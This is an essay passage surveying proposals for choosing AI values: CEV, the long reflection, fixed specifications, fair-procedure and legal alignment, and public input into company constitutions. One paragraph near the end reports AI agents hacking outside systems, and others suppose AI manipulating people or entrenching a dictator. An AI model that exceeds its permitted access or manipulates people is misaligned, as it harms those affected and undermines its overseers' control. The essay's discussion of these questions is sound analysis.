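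Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off. But a good future would shock us. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and even some abolitionists might have wondered whether ending slavery was wise if it led there. A judge who vetoed every shocking outcome would therefore block moral progress, but ignoring the shock could mean approving something monstrous.

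Repeated vetoes also give the judge or the programmers more control over the result. Yudkowsky would allow three attempts, which he calculates as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Arbital gives another reason to limit the number of attempts. Programmers who keep rejecting definitions until one looks right may end up with the first one whose flaws they can't see.

Finally, people might reject what their idealised selves would want. Yudkowsky thinks that between humans, Fred's view is final if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence, which could predict Fred much better than a friend could. But Fred may have no way to check a claim about what he would believe after a thousand years of thought, whereas he can open box B and see the diamond. Yudkowsky even suggests that the AI shouldn't explain its reasons, so that people keep working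 out their own philosophies. He says CEV has no moral authority and nobody has to change their mind to match it. This respects people's opinions but gives them no control over what the AI does.

The rule that distant selves can forbid things more easily than they can command them would protect people from some of this. But two days after writing it, Yudkowsky decided that it might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace and perhaps didn't belong in the AI's initial instructions.

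### Bostrom's indirect methods

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats CEV as one example of what he calls indirect normativity, which means giving the AI a way of finding out which values to have. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a blog post about the book, lists this as one of four ways to give an AI acceptable motives. Programmers could also write the motives down, as Isaac Asimov did with his laws of robotics, "domesticate" the AI by keeping its ambitions small, or "augment" a mind that already has decent motives.

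Haggstrom (2014) discusses another indirect method from the book, moral rightness, in which the programmers tell the AI to do whatever is morally right and rely on its intelligence to discover what that is. This seems to avoid the question of whose values count, because a moral truth would not belong to anybody. But the instruction doesn't refer to anything if there are no moral truths, and if there are, an AI that acts on them could be very bad for us. For example, if total utilitarianism is true, the AI might replace humanity with whatever beings get the most happiness out of the same resources. Under CEV, people could prevent this if they would still hate it on reflection.

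Arbital's objection is that programmers have to give the AI a question it can compute, not just the word "right". This is less of a problem now that language models can interpret ordinary moral language. But Gabriel's point about moral truth still applies, because these models have learned only what people believe is right.

### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill have suggested that people do the reflecting themselves. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill describes their idea of a long reflection as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what the most flourishing society would be. People would not have to accept a machine's prediction of their conclusions, because they could wait to see what they concluded.

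Viatopia is MacAskill's more general term for the intermediate kind of society he wants to work towards, one that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A long reflection is one form it could take. He again compares humanity to a teenager, who can get a good education without yet knowing what career to choose. He rejects aiming directly at an ideal society because earlier generations' utopias usually look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks it is not enough to solve urgent problems one at a time, because that doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

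His provisional list of what viatopia might need includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and to trade. The list also includes keeping many different futures possible, encouraging reflection, and arranging debates so that better arguments win over time. Since it includes wealth and scientific knowledge, people now alive would have to postpone only irreversible choices and wouldn't necessarily have to wait for better medicine.

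It matters whether a viatopia is a society that *will* reach a near-best future or one that *can*. *Why viatopia is important* quotes another of MacAskill's definitions, on which society "can guide itself" there. A society could have everything on the list and still choose badly, and MacAskill doubts that people's values would converge. Such a society would have been a failed viatopia on the "can" definition but never a viatopia on the "on track" definition, though nobody could have been sure beforehand that it wasn't one.

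To keep many futures possible, a society would have to forbid some things, presumably including permanent world constitutions and self-copying probes that would settle other galaxies before anyone had decided whether to settle them. In the essay for Forethought, MacAskill doesn't say who would enforce such bans, but it is hard to see how they could last without enforcement. If 100 groups could launch probes and each had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that none would launch any for a century would be about one in 20,000.

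An authority strong enough to stop all 100 might also be strong enough to keep power indefinitely, perhaps using the same stored values and loyal AI that could make a dictatorship permanent. It could then choose the final values itself. Sharing power among several governments would make this harder, but it could also make the reflection impossible to end. If five governments each have a veto, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to end the reflection, the chance that all five agree is about 3%. If the reflection never ended, people who never wanted to leave Earth would get the outcome they wanted.

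MacAskill also wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. This is sensible if the structures are good, but it limits the options of anybody who wants different ones. So a long reflection does not postpone all the important choices. People would need to agree quite early about who may use force, what counts as irreversible, and how the reflection can end.

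Another difficulty is that reflection favors people who enjoy argument and have time for it, and traditions that treat moral beliefs as open to revision. Someone who thinks that God has already revealed how to live may see centuries of debate as disobedience. Education, MacAskill's example of keeping options open, also closes some options. Amish parents usually take their children out of school at about 14, partly because they fear that more schooling would draw them away from the community.

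Defenders of reflection can say that every procedure suits some people better than others, and that this one at least lets the Amish argue their case. I think that is a good reason to prefer a long reflection to an immediate decision by a few companies, but it doesn't show that people who lose the argument should accept the result. The arguments judged "better" could also just be the more persuasive ones, especially if people do most of their thinking with AI's help.

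### How AI assistants could slow changes in values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) models what might happen if everybody had a personal AI assistant. It represents each person's values as a position in a space, usually with 60 dimensions, 40 for the whole society and 20 for local groups. Another position represents the values that would serve people best in current conditions. This second position drifts, as when a population ages, or jumps, as when a new technology changes how people live.

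At every step, four things can change a person's values. The values shift slightly at random, and acquaintances pull them towards the group's average. Experience pulls them towards whatever suits current conditions. The assistant pulls them towards its own record of the person's values. It gradually updates this record as the person's values change, so the values and the record influence each other.

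Without the random changes and the acquaintances, the equations are

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

V is the person's values, M is the assistant's record of them, and E is the values that suit current conditions. The person learns from experience at rate w, and the assistant updates its record at rate λ. The parameter α measures how strongly the assistant influences the person's values. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength", which they acknowledge is not standard usage, and it is different from both intent alignment and value alignment.

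If conditions change at a constant speed, the person's values end up behind by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

steps. The delay therefore depends on the ratio of the assistant's pull to its speed of learning. Conditions may also depend partly on people, since laws and institutions respond to what people value. If people's values are out of date, institutions then change more slowly too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation". With w at its default value of 0.05, and institutions adjusting to people at the same rate, their formulas give these results:

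| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's speed of learning (λ) | Delay in people's values, if conditions don't depend on people | Speed at which conditions change, if institutions follow people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 20 steps | 50% of the outside rate |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 steps | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 steps | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,020 steps | 2% |

Any fixed amount of pull makes the delay longer, so in this model no fixed level is best.

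Tomašev and colleagues also simulate a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People with a weak pull (0.1) recover quickly, but those with a strong pull (0.5) are still far behind when the simulation ends 120 steps later. Tomašev and colleagues describe these people as trapped, since they keep using their assistants because the assistants still match their outdated values.

"Delayed" seems more accurate. With the default settings and no further drift, about 37% of the gap remains in the equations after 120 steps with the strong pull, compared with 6% with the weak one. The strongly influenced people would also reach 6% after about 350 steps. Tomašev and colleagues prove in an appendix that the effects of any such shock eventually fade, as long as assistants keep learning.

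Values stay stuck only if the assistant stops learning altogether. With λ at zero and a pull of 0.5, people would move only 9% of the way to the new values and stay there. Values that a developer fixes for all assistants have a similar effect. Suppose two groups live in different conditions, so that on some question +1 suits one and −1 suits the other. If the developer's values are at 0, α is 0.1, and assistants follow the developer as much as their users, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet. With a pull of 0.5, they end up at about +0.17 and −0.17.

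Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment as a remedy. The assistant pulls less while the person's values are far from what suits current conditions, then resumes its pull once the person has caught up. It also has to learn faster during the change. Otherwise its record stays near the old values, and the assistant draws the person back toward them when the pull resumes. In their simulation, people with adaptive assistants reach the new values, while people with a fixed pull of 0.8 do not reach them in the time shown.

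But to do this, an assistant has to know which values suit current conditions, which again raises the question of whose values count. Suppose a government starts persecuting a minority, and people who go along with it do better than those who object. In the model, the objectors' values are out of date, so an adaptive assistant would stop reminding them of what they used to believe. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful from harmful change, and that attachment to old values may sometimes protect people. An assistant that learned quickly from its user would avoid much of the delay without having to judge where society should go, though they warn that very fast updating could make values swing back and forth.

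A model like this can show what follows from its assumptions and which quantities are worth measuring, but not whether, or how strongly, real assistants hold people to their old values. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is good evidence that AI can change minds, but the conversations moved people away from their earlier beliefs, which is the opposite of what the model assumes. The model also assumes that an assistant keeps the same influence over people who have stopped using it.

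A step in the model doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, and nobody is born or dies. The results therefore apply within a generation at most, and are very weak evidence about values that might last for millions of years. But they give a reason to worry about a long reflection in which everybody consults an assistant that is slow to detect when they change their minds.

### Whether any fixed set of values is enough

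Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues on philosophical grounds that no fixed specification of values can by itself keep an increasingly capable AI aligned. This applies to a written constitution as much as to a reward function. Spizzirri has three reasons:

- Facts about what people choose don't determine what anyone ought to choose. A person who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the data look the same.
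- Values such as liberty and equality may have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. An AI can keep them as separate goals, but it still has to trade them off whenever it acts.
- AI changes the world in ways that change what our moral words mean. For example, developers might train an assistant to get its users' consent. If users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, it is no longer clear that their approval is consent.

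The usual solutions also interfere with each other. Collecting more data on people's choices helps less if those choices reflect values with no common scale, and keeping several goals separate helps less if the meaning of each goal keeps changing. Spizzirri doesn't claim to have proved a solution impossible, and thinks fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools. The danger begins when a specification stops changing in response to the process it governs, which Spizzirri calls closure.

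The first two reasons also apply to values that can change. A parliament that revises its laws every year still has to decide what people ought to do, and to weigh liberty against equality without a common scale. Only the third is a reason to prefer values that can change, and it seems a strong one for a system that will operate for centuries.

CEV is hard to classify in these terms. Programmers set its starting question, but the AI can replace that question if idealised people would want a different one. A long reflection is more obviously open to revision, since people can keep changing their minds until it ends.

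Revising values later can also make them worse. For example, an assistant that had won its users' trust might persuade them to accept a weaker definition of consent. Some rules, such as a rule that AI must never help anyone stage a coup, are useful because the people they govern can't revise them. Developers who want to leave values open therefore still have to decide now which rules should stay fixed and who may change the rest.

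## Choosing values now by a fair procedure

People who disagree about values may still be able to agree on how to choose principles for AI, without waiting for a long reflection. Neighbours who vote for rival parties usually accept the same election result, and Gabriel hopes for something similar with AI. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs would consider fair, not to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. Even a true theory could become a form of domination if it were built into powerful machines over people's objections.

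If this works, premise 4 can refer to whatever principles come out of a fair procedure instead of "human values". But the premise's claim about the future then needs separate support, because people can fairly choose mediocre principles, just as fair elections can produce bad governments.

### Three ways to agree on principles

Suppose a father asks his AI assistant to read his 16-year-old daughter's messages and tell him whether she is seeing anyone. Gabriel discusses three ways people might choose the principles that determine what the assistant does.

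One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for principles that people accept for different reasons. Human rights are the best candidate. A Christian might support a right not to be tortured because life is sacred, and an atheist because torture causes suffering, but both would want AI to respect it. Rights against harm have wide support but rule out only some actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give an AI more guidance, but fewer people accept them. The consensus settles very little about the father's request, since most people think both that teenagers deserve some privacy and that parents should protect them.

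Codes of AI ethics have the same weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 such codes, which found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies wrote the largest share, and very few codes came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to talk of a consensus.

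Rawls also proposed the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. Someone who could be either the father or the daughter would probably let the assistant warn him of serious danger, but not report on her love life. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want safe AI and, more tentatively, AI that leaves room for human control. They might also want AI to do the most good for the worst-off, since any of them could turn out to be poor. On a strict version of that principle, an assistant that mainly helped office workers in rich countries would not count as value-aligned.

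*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) reports five studies of this idea, with 2,508 participants. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a group game where some players had worse positions than others. Those who didn't know their own position more often told the assistant to help the worst-off player, and they were more likely to stand by that choice after learning their position. This is encouraging, but the studies hid only people's positions in a game. Rawls's veil also hides their moral beliefs, which nobody can really set aside during a study.

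The remaining route is social choice, which combines people's actual views. Adding up everyone's preferences runs into Arrow's theorem and the other problems with averaging. Gabriel also considers a more democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on the high-level rules and delegate the details. People have more reason to feel bound by a rule they actually endorsed in a vote than by one they would have endorsed behind the veil of ignorance. But most 16-year-olds, unlike their parents, can't vote, which matters in the father's case.

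The three routes could therefore lead to different answers, and someone has to choose among them. They also assume that people are free and equal. A man who believes God gave fathers authority over their households already rejects that assumption, and he would be right to say that the procedure isn't neutral. It might still be the best one available, if more people can accept it than could accept any alternative.

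### What people can claim from an AI

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this approach into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims, in which AI should follow the principles that a fair process produces. They reject two popular targets for alignment, an AI that follows human intentions and an AI that is helpful, honest and harmless. They think neither target gives enough guidance to a system that deals with several people at once, or takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to the people affected.

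*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome, who thinks of a claim as something owed to a particular person, not just something that person wants. If a hospital has one dose of a drug, a patient who needs it has a claim to it because the hospital owes her care. If her rich uncle would pay for a new ward in gratitude, that is another reason to give her the dose, but it doesn't strengthen her claim. Gabriel and Keeling want AI to be justifiable to everyone its actions affect, so people who never use a system can have claims on it too.

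For example, suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to write an online review of a plumber who flooded her kitchen. She wants the review to include that he was drunk, which she suspects because he was slurring his words. Three parties have claims:

- **The woman** has a claim to warn other people about what happened, and to the help she is paying for.
- **The plumber** has a claim that nobody presents a guess as a fact when it could ruin his business. He has no claim to be spared an accurate bad review.
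- **The developer** has a claim not to be drawn into libel and to set reasonable terms for its product. It also has an interest in keeping the woman's subscription, and in pleasing the plumber if he buys advertising from it, but neither interest gives it a claim against them.

An AI that followed the woman's intentions would write that the plumber was drunk. One that put harmlessness first might refuse to help, since even an accurate review would lose him customers. To treat the customer, the plumber and the developer fairly, the assistant could write a blunt account of the flood and leave out the accusation. People who didn't know which of the three they would be could probably accept a principle such as helping people report what they saw without presenting damaging suspicions as facts.

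It is less clear whether the review should mention the slurring. The woman did notice it, but readers will assume the plumber was drunk, and he may have had a stroke. He isn't part of the conversation, so he can't explain. An assistant can give his interests some weight, but he can't give his side unless he has some way to challenge the review afterwards.

Claims can also differ in strength, and Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. Suppose two youth clubs have claims to a grant that can't be divided, and the strengths of their claims are in the ratio 60 to 40. A lottery weighted 60 to 40 is fair because it gives each club a chance proportional to its claim. If 20 funders all relied on the same AI to choose between these clubs, and it always picked the stronger claim, the first club would get all 20 grants. If the AI ran a weighted lottery for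 each grant instead, the second club would get about eight. By similar reasoning, a 60% majority has no claim to control every AI system.

Once people have agreed on principles, someone still has to interpret them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that in a substantial share of the comparisons used to train AI, the principles either conflict or don't favour one answer over the other. So if the public chooses the principles and a company interprets them, the company keeps much of the choice. Razeghi adds that many of these judgements appear only in the answers a model gives in use, so an auditor who tests it on a different set of answers may miss them.

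### Serving many values or following the law

Developers could also try to build AI that serves people with different values, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions. If someone asks whether eating meat is wrong, an AI could describe the range of reasonable views, answer from a viewpoint the user has chosen, or give each view as often as people in some population hold it. The approach works better for answers than for actions, since an AI that orders a school's lunches has to choose what to serve.

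Another possibility is to align AI with the law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues' *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes a legally aligned AI as one that behaves as the law would require of a person in its place. For example, it wouldn't lie to sell a product, whether or not fraud law applies to software. Kolt and colleagues argue that law in a democracy ideally comes from public procedures that people recognise as legitimate, whereas companies write most of the rules that AI follows now. Courts also have long experience of applying general rules to cases nobody foresaw, which could help with the problem of interpretation.

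| | Pluralistic alignment | Legal alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Minorities | Their views are among the answers if developers collect them, but they may lose when the AI has to do one thing | Constitutional rights and anti-discrimination law protect them where such laws exist |
| Unjust laws | The AI can present the objectors' case, but this doesn't settle whether it should obey | The AI obeys, unless its designers exclude some laws or let ethical rules override them |
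| People outside the jurisdiction | They count only if the developer's chosen population includes them | Their protection depends on which country's law the AI follows |

Kolt and colleagues present law as a lower bound, to which developers can add other safeguards. Those safeguards help when the law permits too much, but not when it requires something wrong. In the United States, the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery. An AI that followed the law would have helped the slave-catchers. Developers could allow an AI to refuse, but then somebody has to decide which laws are unjust. Pluralistic alignment would not necessarily have done better, since a developer of the time might have collected opinions only from people who could vote.

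Choosing which jurisdiction's law an AI should follow is also difficult. Suppose a student in London uses an assistant, running on servers in Ireland, to write an article mocking the king of Thailand. This is legal in Britain but a crime in Thailand. If an AI had to follow the law of every country where its actions affected someone, the strictest country's law would limit what everyone could write. If it followed only the user's law, a fraudster in a country that allowed cheating foreigners could use the AI to do so. Kolt and colleagues list several options, including the location of the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected, and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among them.

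Over a very long future, law has the advantage that people can change it. An AI that followed the current law would change with it, instead of keeping the values of the year it was trained. But the law being changeable would also help anyone who used AI to seize power, because they could then rewrite the law the AI followed.

### Who writes the rules now

AI companies mostly write the rules for their own systems. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026 it published a long version, which replaced an earlier list of principles. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, led the writing, and Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Anthropic expects to revise the text as it learns more, and nobody outside the company has a vote on the changes. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic,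 concentrate power illegitimately, but Anthropic could remove that rule.

OpenAI published the first version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024. OpenAI staff write and revise it. OpenAI's rules rank above instructions from businesses that build products on its models, and those instructions rank above the user's. The text is in the public domain, so anyone may copy and edit it, but only OpenAI can change the version it applies to its models.

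Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare what a model does with what it is supposed to do. However, Kolt and colleagues complain that decisions about what to include are often opaque and get too little public input. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) says the historian Jill Lepore has lamented that Anthropic developed its constitution without a public convention. Small groups of outsiders have sometimes drafted a democracy's constitution. American officials wrote the first draft of Japan's in about a week in 1946, for example, but the Japanese parliament then debated, amended and approved it. Nobody outside Anthropic has similar power to amend or approve Claude's constitution.

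In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to writing values down as ordinary text, because nothing in the text separates lasting values from political slogans. For example, an AI moderator with a vague rule against slurs might ban members of a minority for using a slur they had reclaimed. The researchers would rather record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values, but acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

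Better-written values would not help much if a company had a strong financial reason to ignore them. A social media company, for example, may want a system that keeps people scrolling. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align institutions as well as AI.

### Asking the public

A company doesn't need new training methods to involve the public. Baum and Steingrüber (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that either experts or the people affected could decide what goes into a constitution.

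Anthropic tried the second approach in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both. Each statement's score was roughly the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did.

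Suppose one group contains 90% of the participants and the other contains 10%. If 80% of the large group and 20% of the small group accept a rule, it has 74% support overall but scores only 0.16. A rule that 55% of each group accepts scores 0.30 and ranks higher. This scoring method gives a minority much more influence than a simple vote would, but only if the minority's members vote alike on the questions that participants happened to raise.

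About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and it put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic later added a principle about disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The experiment showed that developers can train a usable model on public input, but Anthropic still decided which results to keep.

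OpenAI ran a different exercise in 2025, which it called collective alignment. It asked over 1,000 people from about 20 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a set of difficult requests and explain their rankings. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings mostly agreed. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some of these, mainly as clarifications, and put off or rejected others, including a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences.

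A sample of this size can reveal a badly worded rule, but it can't represent the world. An even split of 1,000 people across 20 countries would give 50 per country, and even a random sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population would have a 37% chance of being absent from the whole sample. Participants also had to choose among answers OpenAI supplied, so they couldn't say they would rather not have a chatbot do the job at all.

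Larger samples would not satisfy every critic. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither crowdsourcing nor the usual training methods can justify a moral answer, or make it politically legitimate, when reasonable people disagree about it.

### Good behaviour and the right to decide

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Abiri calls power legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holder uses it rightfully. Social media companies gave far more people a way to speak in public, but many users still asked why a handful of companies should set the rules. Similarly, an AI could give excellent advice to everyone on Earth without giving its developer any right to choose the principles behind that advice.

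Companies can make their decisions fairer without answering this objection. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes the board's reasoning. These reviews can make Meta apply its rules more consistently, but they don't justify Meta making the rules. The public exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI have the same limitation, since the participants did not choose who would organise them or who would have the final say.

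Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Important rules should come from institutions that a community already accepts as authoritative. People should get the reasons for these rules in a form they understand. Anyone affected should be able to ask for an impartial review. The third principle would help the plumber, who could have his side heard and a misleading review corrected.

Abiri's sense of legitimacy is harder to apply to AI that people use everywhere, because no institution has authority over the whole world. In a country without free elections, the ruler may control the recognised institutions. People can also be mistaken about who is legitimate. If a dictator's AI persuaded everyone that he deserved to rule, he would be legitimate in Abiri's sense. Anyone who thinks he would still have no right to rule needs a moral standard as well, such as Gabriel and Keeling's requirement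 that power be justifiable to the people it affects.

The economist Daron Acemoglu raises a related question in an essay that Social Europe published in October 2026 and The Korea Times ran as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He wrote it after AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside systems. He writes that current models obviously act against human objectives, but asks, "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The leaders of AI companies have become much richer and more powerful, and their interests differ from those of American workers or people in developing countries. He considers preventing rogue AI the more urgent problem, and thinks it calls for a different response from aligning AI with society.

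Acemoglu's remedy mostly addresses the urgent problem. He suspects that companies are distorting their models by training them to score well on crude measures, and he recommends simpler measures and systems confined to narrow tasks. An AI that does only legal work would have fewer ways to go wrong, but its developer would still have to decide how it should treat landlords and tenants. Narrower systems would at least limit how far one company's decision spreads. Gans, also an economist, replies that confining AI to narrow tasks would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few people, which could worsen the problem of who decides.

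In his exchange with Gans, Acemoglu argues that if AI will change society as much as its builders expect, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He considers the objection that most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute. People don't need to know how a neural network works to say whether an assistant should spy on a teenager. Citizens may need a lot more help with rules for distant galaxies or digital minds, but experts would need that help too.

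### People who don't exist yet

If principles for AI could last for millions of years, nearly everyone they affect may not have been born yet. Those people can't vote or take part in a consensus, but someone alive today could speak for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, and in 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba had some residents discuss its plans as though they were living in 2060. A representative can reasonably say that people in the next century will want clean water and a way to change their government. It is much harder to know what people will want in a million years, especially if today's choices shape their values.

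The veil of ignorance looks more promising, because people behind it could also be ignorant of when they will live. They would then have a strong reason not to leave later generations under a permanent dictatorship. But the veil is much less helpful when a choice affects how many people there will be, as when one set of principles leads to 10 billion people whose lives are worth 80 each, and another to 100 billion people whose lives are worth 50 each.

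If everyone behind the veil is certain to exist either way, they will choose the first set and get 80 instead of 50. But suppose they are 100 billion possible people, and never existing counts as zero. The first set then gives each of them a one-in-ten chance of a life worth 80, an expected value of 8, while the second gives each of them 50. Whoever sets up the veil has to decide beforehand whether the possibility of creating more happy people should count. People who accept premise 1 and people who reject it disagree about this question more than most others, so the procedure can't settle it for them.

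Whoever is alive in 2200 will have claims, and people today can predict some of them without knowing who will make them. (Philosophers disagree about whether a policy can wrong people who would never have been born without it.) But if a claim is something owed to a particular person, someone who never exists has none, not even a claim to exist. Longtermists who want to fill the galaxy with new lives therefore need a reason other than claims.

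If no procedure can properly represent future people, even a unanimous vote of everyone alive can't give them a say in rules they will never be able to change. People could respond by limiting what a vote may decide, for example by having principles for AI expire after 25 years unless the people then alive renewed them. But a rule against AI helping with coups would expire too, and a would-be dictator would only have to block its renewal. It would be safer to keep such a rule in force until a large majority voted to repeal it, though a minority could then prevent later generations from correcting a mistake in it.

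Some choices, such as whether to launch probes to other galaxies, can bind later generations under any voting rules. People alive today must make them without the consent of those who come later, but they can still ask which option would leave later people better able to change course. Preventing extinction usually passes this test easily, but giving permanent control to an AI that nobody can correct fails it, even if a fair vote chose the AI's values.
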